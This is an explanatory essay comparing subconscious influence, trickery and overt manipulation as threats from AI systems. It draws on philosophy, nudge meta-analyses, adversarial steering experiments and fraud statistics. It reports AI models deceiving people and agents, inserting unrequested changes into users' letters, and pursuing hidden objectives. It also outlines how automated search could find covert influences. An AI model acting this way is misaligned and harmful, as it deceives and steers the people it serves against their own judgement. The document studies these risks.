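# Subconscious influence, trickery and overt manipulation as threats from AI systems

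## The three categories and how to tell them apart

In everyday speech, manipulation means getting people to believe or do something by means other than giving them good reasons. Philosophers have tried to define it more precisely since the 1970s. AI researchers now study it too, because chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) talk with people at length, draft text that people read, and act inside the software people use. Each of these activities gives an AI system a chance to steer someone, whether or not anyone wants it to.

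People differ in what they notice when something steers them. A shopper may never realise that a product's position on the shelf affected their choice. The victim of a phone scam notices the caller but believes a lie about who is calling. A parent whose child has nagged for a week to get a phone recognises the pressure but still buys it.

The shopper's case is an example of subconscious influence, which works without the target noticing it. The target is the person whose belief or behaviour someone is trying to change. This category includes hidden stimuli, the order of options and a slant in suggested text. The fraud is an example of trickery, which works by giving the target a false belief, for example about who is speaking, what is true or what will happen. The nagging is an example of overt manipulation, which the target can see and which works by pressure or inducement. Guilt, authority,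 threats and bribes also belong in this category.

Two questions do most of the sorting. Does the target notice the influence? And does the influence depend on a false belief?

People can notice a tactic without noticing its effect on them. In *Between Reason and Coercion*, Blumenthal-Barby (2012) asks both whether people know that someone is intentionally influencing them and whether they know the mechanism. For example, someone who hears that 86% of the population wear seat belts may buckle up without realizing that this social norm influenced them. A boss who announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers uses the same kind of norm, but the employees feel the pressure. Which category a tactic falls into therefore depends on what the particular target is aware of on that occasion.

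### One payment, three routes

Suppose somebody wants an accounts clerk to approve payment of a €38,000 invoice. The firm has used the supplier before, but there is no purchase order.

The subconscious route works through how the screen presents the invoice. The payment software places it forty-first in a batch of fifty routine ones, with "approve" already selected. An accurate AI-written summary opens with the supplier's record of punctual deliveries and mentions the missing purchase order in its last line. If a colleague later asked the clerk why she approved the invoice, she would say that it looked in order.

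In an example of trickery, a clerk receives an email under the finance director's name saying that the supplier has changed banks and the money must leave today. A phone call in a cloned copy of the director's voice confirms it. The clerk notices the request, and probably the hurry too, but doesn't realize that the director has nothing to do with it. Security specialists call this social engineering, which means getting into a system or obtaining money by influencing people rather than attacking machines. The term is broader than trickery, since it also covers bribing the clerk.

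In the overt manipulation case, her real manager wants the payment made before the quarter ends and does not pretend that the paperwork exists. He calls her four times in an afternoon, tells her the whole team will suffer for her stubbornness, mentions that he writes her annual review, and offers her Friday off. She approves the payment even though she thinks it is wrong. The manager has leverage, which means he can do or withhold something the target cares about.

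An AI system could write the summary or speak in the director's voice. If a firm let an AI agent assign shifts or draft performance reviews, the agent could also have leverage over the firm's staff. Any of these attempts can use personalisation, which means adapting a message to what the influencer knows or infers about one target. The software can learn where the clerk's attention flags, the forged email can mention a colleague she trusts, and the threat can target what she most fears losing.

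An honest requester would send the clerk the signed contract and the delivery note and let her check them. This is rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind with reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. The two questions don't distinguish it from overt manipulation, because in both cases the clerk notices the influence and it rests on no falsehood. The difference is whether the influence bears on the decision she is supposed to make. The contract bears on whether the firm owes the money. The manager's temper gives her a reason to approve the invoice, but that reason concerns her own comfort and would apply equally to a fraudulent invoice.

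Coercion is the most extreme form of overt pressure, a threat so severe that refusing is not a reasonable option. A caller coerces the clerk by credibly threatening to hurt her son.

| | Does the target notice it? | Does it depend on a false belief? | What moves the clerk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subconscious influence | No | No | Layout and emphasis that she never weighs |
| Trickery | She sees the request, not the lie | Yes | The belief that the director is asking |
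| Overt manipulation | Yes | No | The manager's leverage |
| Coercion (the extreme of overt pressure) | Yes | No | A threat she cannot reasonably defy |
| Rational persuasion | Yes | No | The contract and the delivery note |

By the false-belief question, a bluff is trickery, even though it looks like overt pressure. If the manager threatens to dismiss the clerk but has no power to do so, she gives in because she is wrong about what will follow. The same question applies to claims of authority. A real director who pressures a subordinate is using overt pressure, while an impostor who uses the director's name is deceiving her, even if both use the same words.

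### What philosophers have meant by manipulation

Philosophers debate whether one definition of "manipulation" can cover everything people call by that name. Robert Noggle surveys their answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which he substantially revised in March 2026. He begins with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of reasons and will not use force. Noggle lists ten tactics Irving could still use, including charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging, making Tonya doubt her own judgement and threatening to withdraw his friendship. He finds that most theories fall roughly into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

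Read literally, "bypassing reason" means influencing behaviour without any input from deliberation, as hypnosis and subliminal advertising do in popular accounts. Noggle thinks those accounts are wildly exaggerated, and points out that none of Irving's ten tactics would meet so strict a standard. A more usable version equates manipulation with influence that the target doesn't notice. The political theorist Alan Ware proposed something like it in 1981. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) applied it to the internet, defining online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence decisions covertly by exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The idea is still current in AI research. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as often covert.

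Nagging and guilt trips are the best counterexamples to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Nagging is hard to miss, and it would hardly work if nobody noticed it. Some defenders of the claim reply that only the intention must be hidden, as when Iago poses as Othello's friend. But a teenager nagging for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. Expanding the definition to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad, since it would then include dressing well for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

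Theories in the trickery family tie manipulation to deception or to something broader. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) imagined three levers inside a person (belief, desire and emotion), each with an ideal setting. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from that setting. Lying does this to belief, temptation to desire, and Iago's stoking of jealousy to emotion. This account of trickery covers more than false beliefs. It includes a guilt trip that makes someone feel more guilt than the facts warrant. Under the two questions, that guilt trip is overt manipulation, provided the target sees it happening and believes nothing untrue.

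Even the wide version does not easily account for peer pressure. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Taylor, who finds a cheap room in a fraternity house with a heavy drinking culture. He hates drinking but joins in because he feels he must to keep the room. This could happen without anyone misleading him, and his wish to keep the room is sensible.

Pressure accounts place manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early example in their 1986 book on informed consent. A patient who is not convinced that a drug is the best course takes it anyway, because the doctor has made clear that refusal would upset the doctor and the patient is intimidated. Pressure fails as a complete definition because it leaves out pure misdirection. When Iago arranges for Othello to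 come across the handkerchief, nobody is pressuring Othello. Noggle concedes that hardly anyone offers pressure as a complete definition, and that most of the philosophers he cites on this point treat it as one form of manipulation among several.

Faden, Beauchamp and King group all three categories together as "manipulation". As Blumenthal-Barby summarises their scheme, the term covers nearly everything between argument and irresistible threats, including subliminal suggestion, slanted information, lies, guilt, flattery, offers, and threats that a person could resist. She objects that this is too broad, because it makes manipulators of a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture and a husband who cheers up his wife with compliments.

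She proposes dividing influence into "reason-bypassing" kinds, such as defaults, framing and subconscious cues, which people often fail to notice, and "reason-countering" kinds, such as social pressure and appeals to desire, which they often do notice. This is close to the distinction between subconscious and overt influence. Her scheme includes leaving information out but has no separate category for lies.

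### "Either, or" and "a bit of both"

If trickery and pressure are each enough for manipulation and neither is necessary, the obvious fix is to define manipulation as influence by either one. Joel Rudinow took this disjunctive view in 1978. He first defined manipulation as influence by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then treated pressure as a way of playing on a weakness, arguing that it is manipulative only when it targets a weakness that leaves the person unable to resist.

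Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, retells Rudinow's main case. A man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith tells her that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later the police bring him in, having "talked him down", and the clinic admits him. Smith has tricked the police into believing he is a danger to himself. The admitting officer doesn't believe this. Smith told her his plan, and it works because he has arranged things so that she can no longer turn him away. Not everyone considers what he does to the officer manipulation. In his 1996 paper, Noggle preferred to call it "maneuvering", and compared it to herding cattle as opposed to riding a horse.

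Critics of a disjunctive definition object that it doesn't explain why trickery and pressure should both count as manipulation. Klenk adds that "pressure" also needs an analysis, which nobody has supplied. He argues instead that manipulators are negligent, in that they choose a method without caring whether it reveals reasons to the target. Others doubt that any definition will work. These problems matter for a theory of manipulation, but much less for comparing threats. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, suggests that applied ethics can often skip the definition, identify the feature that makes people call an influence manipulative, and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. Separating the three categories is one way to do this.

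In 2003, Patricia Greenspan proposed what Noggle calls a hybrid view, writing that cases of manipulation "seem to have a foot in both" coercion and deception. In one of her examples, a psychology class conditioned its behaviourist professor to leave his favourite corner of the room by looking attentive only when he moved. The class was in effect threatening to withdraw its attention, and the professor did not know that anyone had planned this. The trick needed both the threat and his ignorance to work. Noggle objects that some manipulation involves only one of the two elements, such as peer pressure without any falsehood. This refutes the strict view that manipulation always needs both, but Greenspan did not hold that view. She also discusses faculty meetings where everyone must announce a vote before the secret ballot, a case in which the pressure is quite open.

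The hybrid view has considerable merit as a description of what usually happens, because lies and pressure reinforce each other. The forged email gives the clerk a false belief about the sender, and the deadline and the director's rank then discourage her from making the phone call that would expose it. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mixing among AI agents that tried to sway other AI agents reviewing their requests. The researchers told some agents to use persuasion and forbade them to fabricate, but 57% of those transcripts contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% in the baseline runs. Because the targets were machines, the figure doesn't show how people respond, but it does show that an instruction to use only one kind of influence can fail badly.

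In a mixed case, it helps to ask which parts the influence needed to work. If the clerk would have refused had she known the request was not from the director, the false belief was essential. If she would also have refused without the deadline, the pressure was essential too, and the case belongs in both categories.

### Where threats and bribes belong

Many philosophers would exclude threats from the overt category. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what someone does, and distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. According to Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, the vast majority of accounts since Robert Nozick's in 1969 identify coercion with using threats to put pressure on the will. Joseph Raz explains the distinction by saying that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation perverts the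 way the person chooses among them.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines manipulation as influence that people do not know about. People who know about an influence are persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. This leaves no room for overt manipulation, and the nagged parent is a counterexample. The parent knows about the nagging and does not welcome it, yet it would be strange to call this coercion. Nagging also fails the paper's own definition of coercion, taken from the philosopher Allen Wood, which is narrowing someone's acceptable choices to one, because the parent can still say no.

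Threats also vary in severity. In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, Mandava and Millum (2013) mention a threat to splash someone's shoes with water, which most people would laugh off. They say a threat becomes controlling roughly when the target has no reasonable alternative but to comply. A manager's hint about the annual review falls well short of that and is more like his guilt-tripping than a gun to the head. Treating coercion as the extreme of overt pressure puts all three on one scale and preserves this similarity, which would be lost if the hint were grouped with the gun because both are threats.

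Bribes raise the opposite worry, that the category includes too much. Mandava and Millum hold that an ordinary offer, such as twenty dollars to wash a car, respects a person's autonomy, and calling every wage manipulative would be silly. The manager's offer of a free Friday is different because it rewards the clerk for setting aside her judgement of whether an invoice is sound, which the firm relies on her to make.

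### Other ways of dividing AI influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, draws the lines differently, treating deception as a special case of manipulation and leaving coercion outside it. It also distinguishes efficacy, or how far an AI's attempt at influence changes people, from propensity, or how often the AI uses manipulative tactics. This distinction applies to all three categories. The researchers found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success, so a model that often tries guilt with little effect poses a different problem from one that rarely manipulates people but usually succeeds.

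Smith and colleagues divide influence between agents into persuasion, deception and coercion. Persuasion works through information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, deception introduces falsehoods, and coercion uses threats and penalties. The scheme suits their experiments, in which one agent must get another to agree, but it has two gaps when applied to people. It has no category for influence that the target never notices, and its "persuasion" covers both rational argument and social pressure, so the clerk's contract and her manager's talk of letting the team down fall into the same category.

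In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) explained that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sorts AI influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. Deception is deliberately misinforming a user, and persuasion is directly convincing one. Relationship-seeking is encouraging people to treat the system as a social partner, for instance by mirroring their emotions. Gausen noted that the three often occur together, as when a system lies to win someone over. The list does not include threats, payment, slanted summaries or preselected buttons.

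Relationship-seeking can involve subconscious influence, trickery or overt manipulation. Mirroring can influence people subconsciously, without their ever noticing it. A chatbot that claims to have feelings it does not have is tricking people into a false belief. Once someone is attached to an AI companion, the companion can also manipulate them overtly by threatening to leave.

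## The view that subconscious influence is the gravest threat

Those who consider subconscious influence the gravest threat start from the premise that people cannot resist, report or consent to an influence they do not notice. In the invoice example, the clerk who receives a forged email could still phone the director, and the clerk whose manager bullies her knows what to complain about. But the clerk who approves the forty-first invoice in a batch of fifty sees nothing to complain about, because she thinks she made up her own mind.

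Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as covert influence and explain its harm in terms of autonomy. Autonomous people act for reasons that they recognise and endorse as their own. People who notice an influence can weigh it and may decide to go along with it, but those who don't notice it will later explain their choice with reasons that did not produce it. The three philosophers think digital technology makes such influence easier, because software collects evidence of people's weaknesses, adjusts what each person sees, and becomes so familiar that users stop paying attention to it.

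Hidden influence may also last longer than other kinds. Fraud victims eventually find the money missing, and banks learn from their complaints what to look for, but people don't complain about the order of a list if they don't know it swayed them. Other people can sometimes detect an influence that its target misses. The clerk's firm could preselect "approve" for half its clerks, leave the box empty for the rest, and compare the approval rates. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison, because the company that runs the software holds the records.

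### Clown attacks

A forum post, *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, makes a much stronger claim about social media. A "clown attack" ties an idea to people whom the target looks down on, so that the target avoids the idea for fear of losing status. In one of the post's examples, the people most often seen discussing Edward Snowden's surveillance disclosures are right-wing cranks. The target sees every message but doesn't notice that the choice of messengers has made the subject embarrassing.

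According to the post, a company could discover such a technique without a clever psychologist by using a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which tries several options, records the results and gradually favours whichever works best. A platform could show different combinations of posts to millions of users, measure what they did next, and keep the combinations that moved them in the desired direction. Academic psychologists have only a few hundred participants and must guess which ideas to test, whereas a platform can test nearly everything. The post adds that a feed could reflect real opinion 98% of the time to gain people's trust, and use the other 2% to decide what becomes popular.

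The author is more than 90% confident that human minds are highly vulnerable to clown attacks, and more than 70% confident that these attacks are prevalent and that governments or intelligence agencies use them deliberately. The post's evidence doesn't support the second figure. The examples are serious subjects that disreputable people took up, such as the possible laboratory origin of Covid-19, but this happens without anyone arranging it, and the author acknowledges that an attack would be very hard to distinguish from background noise. The author also places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks our minds are safe. That may be a sensible rule for choosing precautions, but it isn't evidence that an attack took place. The claim about automated search is more useful because researchers can test it, and some have.

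### Subliminal messages and priming

The market researcher James Vicary made up the data for the most famous experiment on subconscious influence. In 1957 he claimed that flashing "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coke" during films, too briefly for the audience to notice, had raised Coca-Cola sales by 18.1% and popcorn sales by more than 57%. He later admitted the fabrication, as *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* recounts, but a review article, *Subliminal Priming*, still presents his sales figures as experimental results. In one survey, 62% of American adults believed that subliminal messages were constantly bombarding them.

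Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus ran a real version in 2006. As a pretext, they asked participants to count how often a different character appeared in strings of capital Bs on a screen, and they flashed the name of a drink, Lipton Ice, among the strings. The participants then chose between drinks. According to *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, the flashed name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice only if they were already thirsty. The article adds that it is hard to prove that participants in such studies did not see the word. *Out-of-context and out-of-scope*, which compares the experiment with hidden instructions in the training data of language models, treats it as evidence that subliminal priming is possible in the laboratory. That is a fair reading, but the effects are weak. *Who does Red Bull give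 wings to?* cites a meta-analytic correlation of about 0.06 between subliminal messages and people's choices, so the messages account for less than half a percent of the variation.

Priming can also use words that people consciously see, if they don't notice the words' effect on them. In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows had students rearrange jumbled sentences. Some students' sentences contained words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "Florida", and those students then took about a second longer than the others to walk down a corridor. The result became a textbook example of how easily hidden cues could direct behaviour.

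Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with more participants, timed them with infrared sensors, and found no difference in walking speed. In a follow-up, they led some of the experimenters to expect slow walking, and the slowing reappeared in those experimenters' participants. An experimenter's expectations may therefore have influenced the students more than the words did. The students didn't notice this influence either, but nobody could exert it by slipping a few words into a text.

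### The dispute over nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without taking any option away. The best-known example is enrolling everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out. Nudges are a better test of the argument than flashed words, because governments and companies use them every day. Reminders and labels are easy to see, but defaults, portion sizes and the order of options often work without people noticing.

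*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average difference of 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d) between nudged and comparison groups. With a difference of that size, the average person in the nudged group would score higher than about 67% of the comparison group. Publication bias can inflate such averages, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

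Two other teams reanalysed the same data, and the effect almost disappeared. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) combined several statistical models of which results get published. Their corrected average was 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0.00 to 0.14. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

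Maier's title is stronger than his results justify. Across all the studies, the data supported an average effect and no effect almost equally. When his team kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average effect rose to 0.11 and the data favoured an effect by about three to one. The evidence against an effect was strong for nudges that give people information but inconclusive for nudges that restructure the choice. This second group includes defaults and comes closest to subconscious influence. Szaszi and colleagues advised against expecting large and consistent effects from nudges, but made an exception for defaults.

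Both teams found that effects varied widely between studies. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, responded that averages of such different studies are meaningless. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (September 2026) went further, arguing that the near-zero average comes partly from an assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve's centre is near zero, there must be about as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, yet 91% of the observed effects are positive. Under the models' assumption, the gap exists because researchers left negative results unpublished. But the same pattern would appear if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired.

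Replication Index then calculated the average among effects in the intended direction and got 0.26 from Maier's model and 0.44 from the other team's type of model. These averages would be positive even if nudges were as likely to backfire as to work, because they leave out effects in the unintended direction. A separate method that does not assume a bell curve gave 0.37 for all positive results, with a wide interval from 0.14 to 0.60. It also predicted that about 72% of the significant positive findings would be significant again in an exact repetition. So some nudges very probably work, though the analysis gives little indication of how often a new one would.

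Larger syntheses haven't settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes one that combined 14 meta-analyses covering about 30 million people. Its average effect was 0.27, which held up under one correction method but fell to 0.004 under another. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered 6,327 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.063 after correction, but the interventions included incentives and training as well as nudges. Effects in practice are also modest. Trials by two government nudge units changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

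### How an AI system could search for influences

The spread of effects matters more than the average to someone who can test many nudges and keep the best. Suppose the true effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which is roughly what Replication Index reports for Maier's model. A designer who picks one nudge at random should expect almost no effect, but one who could measure ten exactly and keep the strongest should expect an effect of about 0.5. The calculation is only illustrative, because some of the spread may be an artefact. Szaszi and colleagues suspect that differences in publication bias produce much of it. One of the largest effects in the collection, d = 3.08 for bigger portions in a cafeteria, came from diners who finished their plates and so all received the same score, which shrank the standard deviation and raised d.

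A researcher needs about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.04 standard deviations at the usual level of statistical significance. This is beyond most psychology laboratories but easy for a popular app.

The search would start with an outcome that the software can record, such as a purchase, a click or a return visit the next day. A language model could write hundreds of versions of a message, and other software could vary the layout, order and timing. The system would show these versions to users at random, then gradually show more people the ones that worked. If it also recorded who responded to which version, it could personalise the choice. No one would need to know why a version worked. No one would need to intend manipulation either, because a system with the ordinary goal of increasing purchases would keep any version that increased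 them, whether through a hidden influence or a clearer product description.

Trial and error on real people is slow, however, and failed attempts may annoy them. A faster method is to build a model of how people choose, let a second program practise on the model, and try only the finished strategy on people.

### The Dezfouli experiment

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. In their main experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. After each choice, they saw a smiley face if they had earned a cent and a sad face if they had not. The researchers picked one square in advance and tried to make people prefer it.

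The researchers required the program to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it couldn't succeed just by putting them all on the favoured square. The program placed rewards before each choice, and people collected one only if they chose a square that held a reward at that moment. Uncollected rewards still counted towards the 25.

The researchers first trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had done a similar task without this program. From a person's past choices and rewards, the network gave the probability of each possible next choice. Training minimised

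L = −Σ log π(a),

where a is the choice a person actually made, π(a) is the probability that the network gave to it, and the sum runs over all people and all trials. The loss is lowest when the network gives high probability to what people really did.

They then froze this model and trained a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Before each choice the adversary could put a reward on one square, the other, both or neither. It earned a point whenever the simulated person chose the favoured square, so it learned to maximise

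E[number of favoured choices], with 25 rewards on each square.

Finally, the adversary played against 157 people recruited online. After each choice, the first network updated its summary of that person's history, and the adversary used the summary to place the next rewards. People chose the favoured square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without steering, since both squares had the same number of rewards.

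In simulations, the adversary began by rewarding the favoured square several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on it, the adversary placed rewards on the other square, where they went uncollected. It also rewarded the favoured square less often, to save some rewards for later. If the simulated person strayed, it briefly increased the rewards on the favoured square. Some simulated people tended to switch straight back if they tried the other square and got no reward, so the adversary placed a reward on that square just after they had left it.

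Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method on two other tasks. In one, people pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one. Rearranging the order of the shapes raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials, even though this adversary received no information about the individual. The other was an investment game in which people handed money to the adversary, the experimenter tripled it, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings returned a lot at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. Another, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, reduced the gap between them, so the method can also serve a goal that many people would welcome.

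These experiments are the best evidence for the search argument, but they involve very small stakes and immediate feedback. The adversary also did better against the model (76.4%) than against people (70%). The researchers suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. They also warn that a model of ordinary behaviour can fail when an adversary pushes people into unusual situations.

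It is also unclear whether all of this counts as subconscious influence. People saw all the smiley faces but did not notice the rule behind them. If they concluded that one square simply held more rewards, they had a false belief, and the influence was partly trickery.

A hand-written rule later did about as well on the same task. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their entry in a competition with the same limit of 25 rewards per option. They guessed that people like regularity, so their program rewarded every second choice of the favoured option, then every third, and so on, and suspended the pattern whenever someone tried the alternative. It steered 69.8% of choices, the best result among the entries they compared. The steering also cost people money. Participants who split their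 choices fairly evenly earned about 28 rewards, while the others earned about 25.

The competition's organisers concluded instead, in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), that mathematical models of choice were the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. Whichever conclusion is right, a good psychological guess worked about as well as the two neural networks. The networks' advantage is that nobody had to supply the guess, and the same method worked on three different tasks.

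Other researchers have since applied the method in settings closer to ordinary uses of AI. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, modelled how people combine an AI system's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to push people towards particular decisions. The participants' decisions changed, and they often noticed nothing odd about the explanations. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), a study of only 25 teams, an AI assistant behaved well towards the teams for ten rounds and worked against them for the next fifteen. The assistant significantly lowered the teams' scores when it used a model learned from data, but had no statistically significant effect when it used a hand-built model of human thinking.

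An AI may not need an elaborate set-up to influence people in conversation. Sabour (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an AI agent to consult about purchases and personal conflicts. Some agents had a hidden objective, and these shifted people's preferences and decisions. Those also given established psychological tactics were no more effective than those given only the objective. Participants could see the agents' advice but not the aim behind it.

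### Pictures, drafts and feeds

An AI system can also change what people perceive. Tiny changes to an image, calculated from a neural network's own weights, can make the network mistake a vase for a cat. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, a 2023 study, found that such changes affect people as well. When asked which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, participants chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance. The effect was far smaller on people than on machines, and the researchers did not test whether it would change any practical decision. But the study shows that a search run entirely on a machine, without any data about human behaviour, can find image changes that influence human perception.

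Writing assistants affect opinions more directly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favored one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. Users could see and ignore each suggestion, so only the slant across many suggestions was hidden. The survey immediately followed the writing task, so the study doesn't show how long the change lasted.

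Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that change what a document does. In a simulated investment, 360 participants decided to withdraw their money and told an assistant to write a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant was scripted to write a letter that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the difference. Forty-five of the 60 sent it. As a group, the 60 rated their assistant no higher on trying to change their minds than did participants whose assistant wrote the letter they had asked for.

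Of the 45 participants, 34 said afterwards that they wanted suspension, and so did 26 of the 60 whose assistant had written the letter they asked for. The result therefore does not show that the assistant fooled 75% of people. Yang could not establish whether people noticed the change before sending the letter. The clearest cases are the other 11, who sent a suspension letter but still said they wanted to cancel. If they believed that the letter cancelled the investment, the assistant tricked them, even though the full text was on their screens.

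Current models sometimes make such changes without being told to. Yang had six models discuss a decision with a simulated executive, who then reversed it and asked for a letter. Of the 197 letters the models delivered, 71 contained changes that the executive had not requested, mostly apologies or conciliatory phrases. In another scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email to the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the model wrote that the company was pausing or delaying its plan to sell shares. These figures measure how often the models made such changes, not how many real users would send the messages.

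The largest experiments have been on social media feeds. For a week in 2012, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts that 689,003 users saw, and Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, but the difference was about one word in a thousand (d = 0.02), which only a study of this size could have detected.

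More selective changes can have larger effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of more than 1,200 users of X during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down. After ten days, people's feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the experiment tested one idea the researchers already had rather than searching for the most effective ranking.

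### Can small effects add up?

Sceptics can accept nearly all of these findings and still doubt that subconscious influence is a grave threat. The effects are mostly small, and they depend on conditions an influencer may not control. Karremans's flashed word worked on people who were already thirsty. *Emotion Beyond Bias* similarly reports that nudges work better when people already want the option being promoted. On this evidence, hidden influence mainly sways people between options they already find acceptable.

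The usual reply is that a machine can search many people and trials for small effects, then add them together. Researchers have tested the search, and it works in simple settings. Dezfouli's adversary used a series of one-cent rewards to create a strong preference, and the competition entry shows that people will give up some money under such steering. We can't infer much from either result about a choice of pension or political party. The adversary got feedback on each move within seconds, whereas a program trying to change votes would have to rely on substitutes such as clicks, which may not track votes closely.

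A change of 1.4 percentage points, the average in the nudge units' trials, would alter 140,000 decisions among ten million people. Kaiser and colleagues note that small effects can matter when they last and reach whole populations. A 1.4-point change could decide a close election if votes responded as the behaviours in those trials did. But the trials did not test that, and in a real campaign the other side would also be trying to influence people.

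The least tested part of the reply is the claim that many small influences can add up to a large change in one person. A default, a slanted summary and a re-ranked feed may all depend on the same moments of inattention, in which case the second and third would add little to the first. Repeated influence can have lasting effects. After households stopped receiving regular reports on their energy use, the reports' effect shrank by only 10 to 20% a year. But those reports were visible and repeated the same message about a single habit. None of the experiments here combined different hidden influences on the same people for months and measured whether their beliefs changed more than they would have under any one influence.

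## The view that trickery is the gravest threat

The harm from trickery is visible in bank records, whereas nobody has measured what months of hidden influence do to a person. Fraudsters already take billions of dollars a year by deceiving people about who is asking, what they are buying or where their money is going. They need no new discovery about the mind, because such lies worked long before computers. Much of the work is writing plausible messages, keeping up a conversation and imitating a face or a voice, all of which language models and media generators now do well.

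Trickery can also move people beyond the options they find acceptable, because a false belief can lead them to do something they would refuse to do if they knew the facts. The accounts clerk would never knowingly pay a thief, but the more conscientiously she follows the finance director's instructions, the more likely the forged email is to work.

Security agencies' rankings of crimes and ways of breaking into networks point towards trickery, although they don't compare kinds of influence. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reported in its *Threat Landscape* for 2025 that phishing was the most common way into networks, accounting for about 60% of the intrusions it analysed. Phishing means sending messages that impersonate someone trustworthy to obtain money, passwords or access. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, chief executives named online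 fraud as their main worry, although security chiefs still named ransomware, a form of extortion. *AI Deception* (2024), by Peter Park and colleagues, argued that regulators should require strict risk assessments for any AI system capable of deceiving people.

### What fraud costs, with and without AI

The latest official US figures, for 2025, are based on public complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). IC3 (2026) reported total losses of more than $20 billion, with investment fraud the largest part. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) gives the total as $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before, and attributes 85% of it to fraud. Phishing and similar impersonation drew 191,561 complaints, more than twice as many as extortion.

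IC3 also gave AI its own section for the first time, as SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) notes. PPC Land reports 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of about $893 million.

| IC3 figures for 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |
| Online fraud | about 453,000 | $17.7 billion | $39,000 |
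| Complaints that refer to AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $40,000 |

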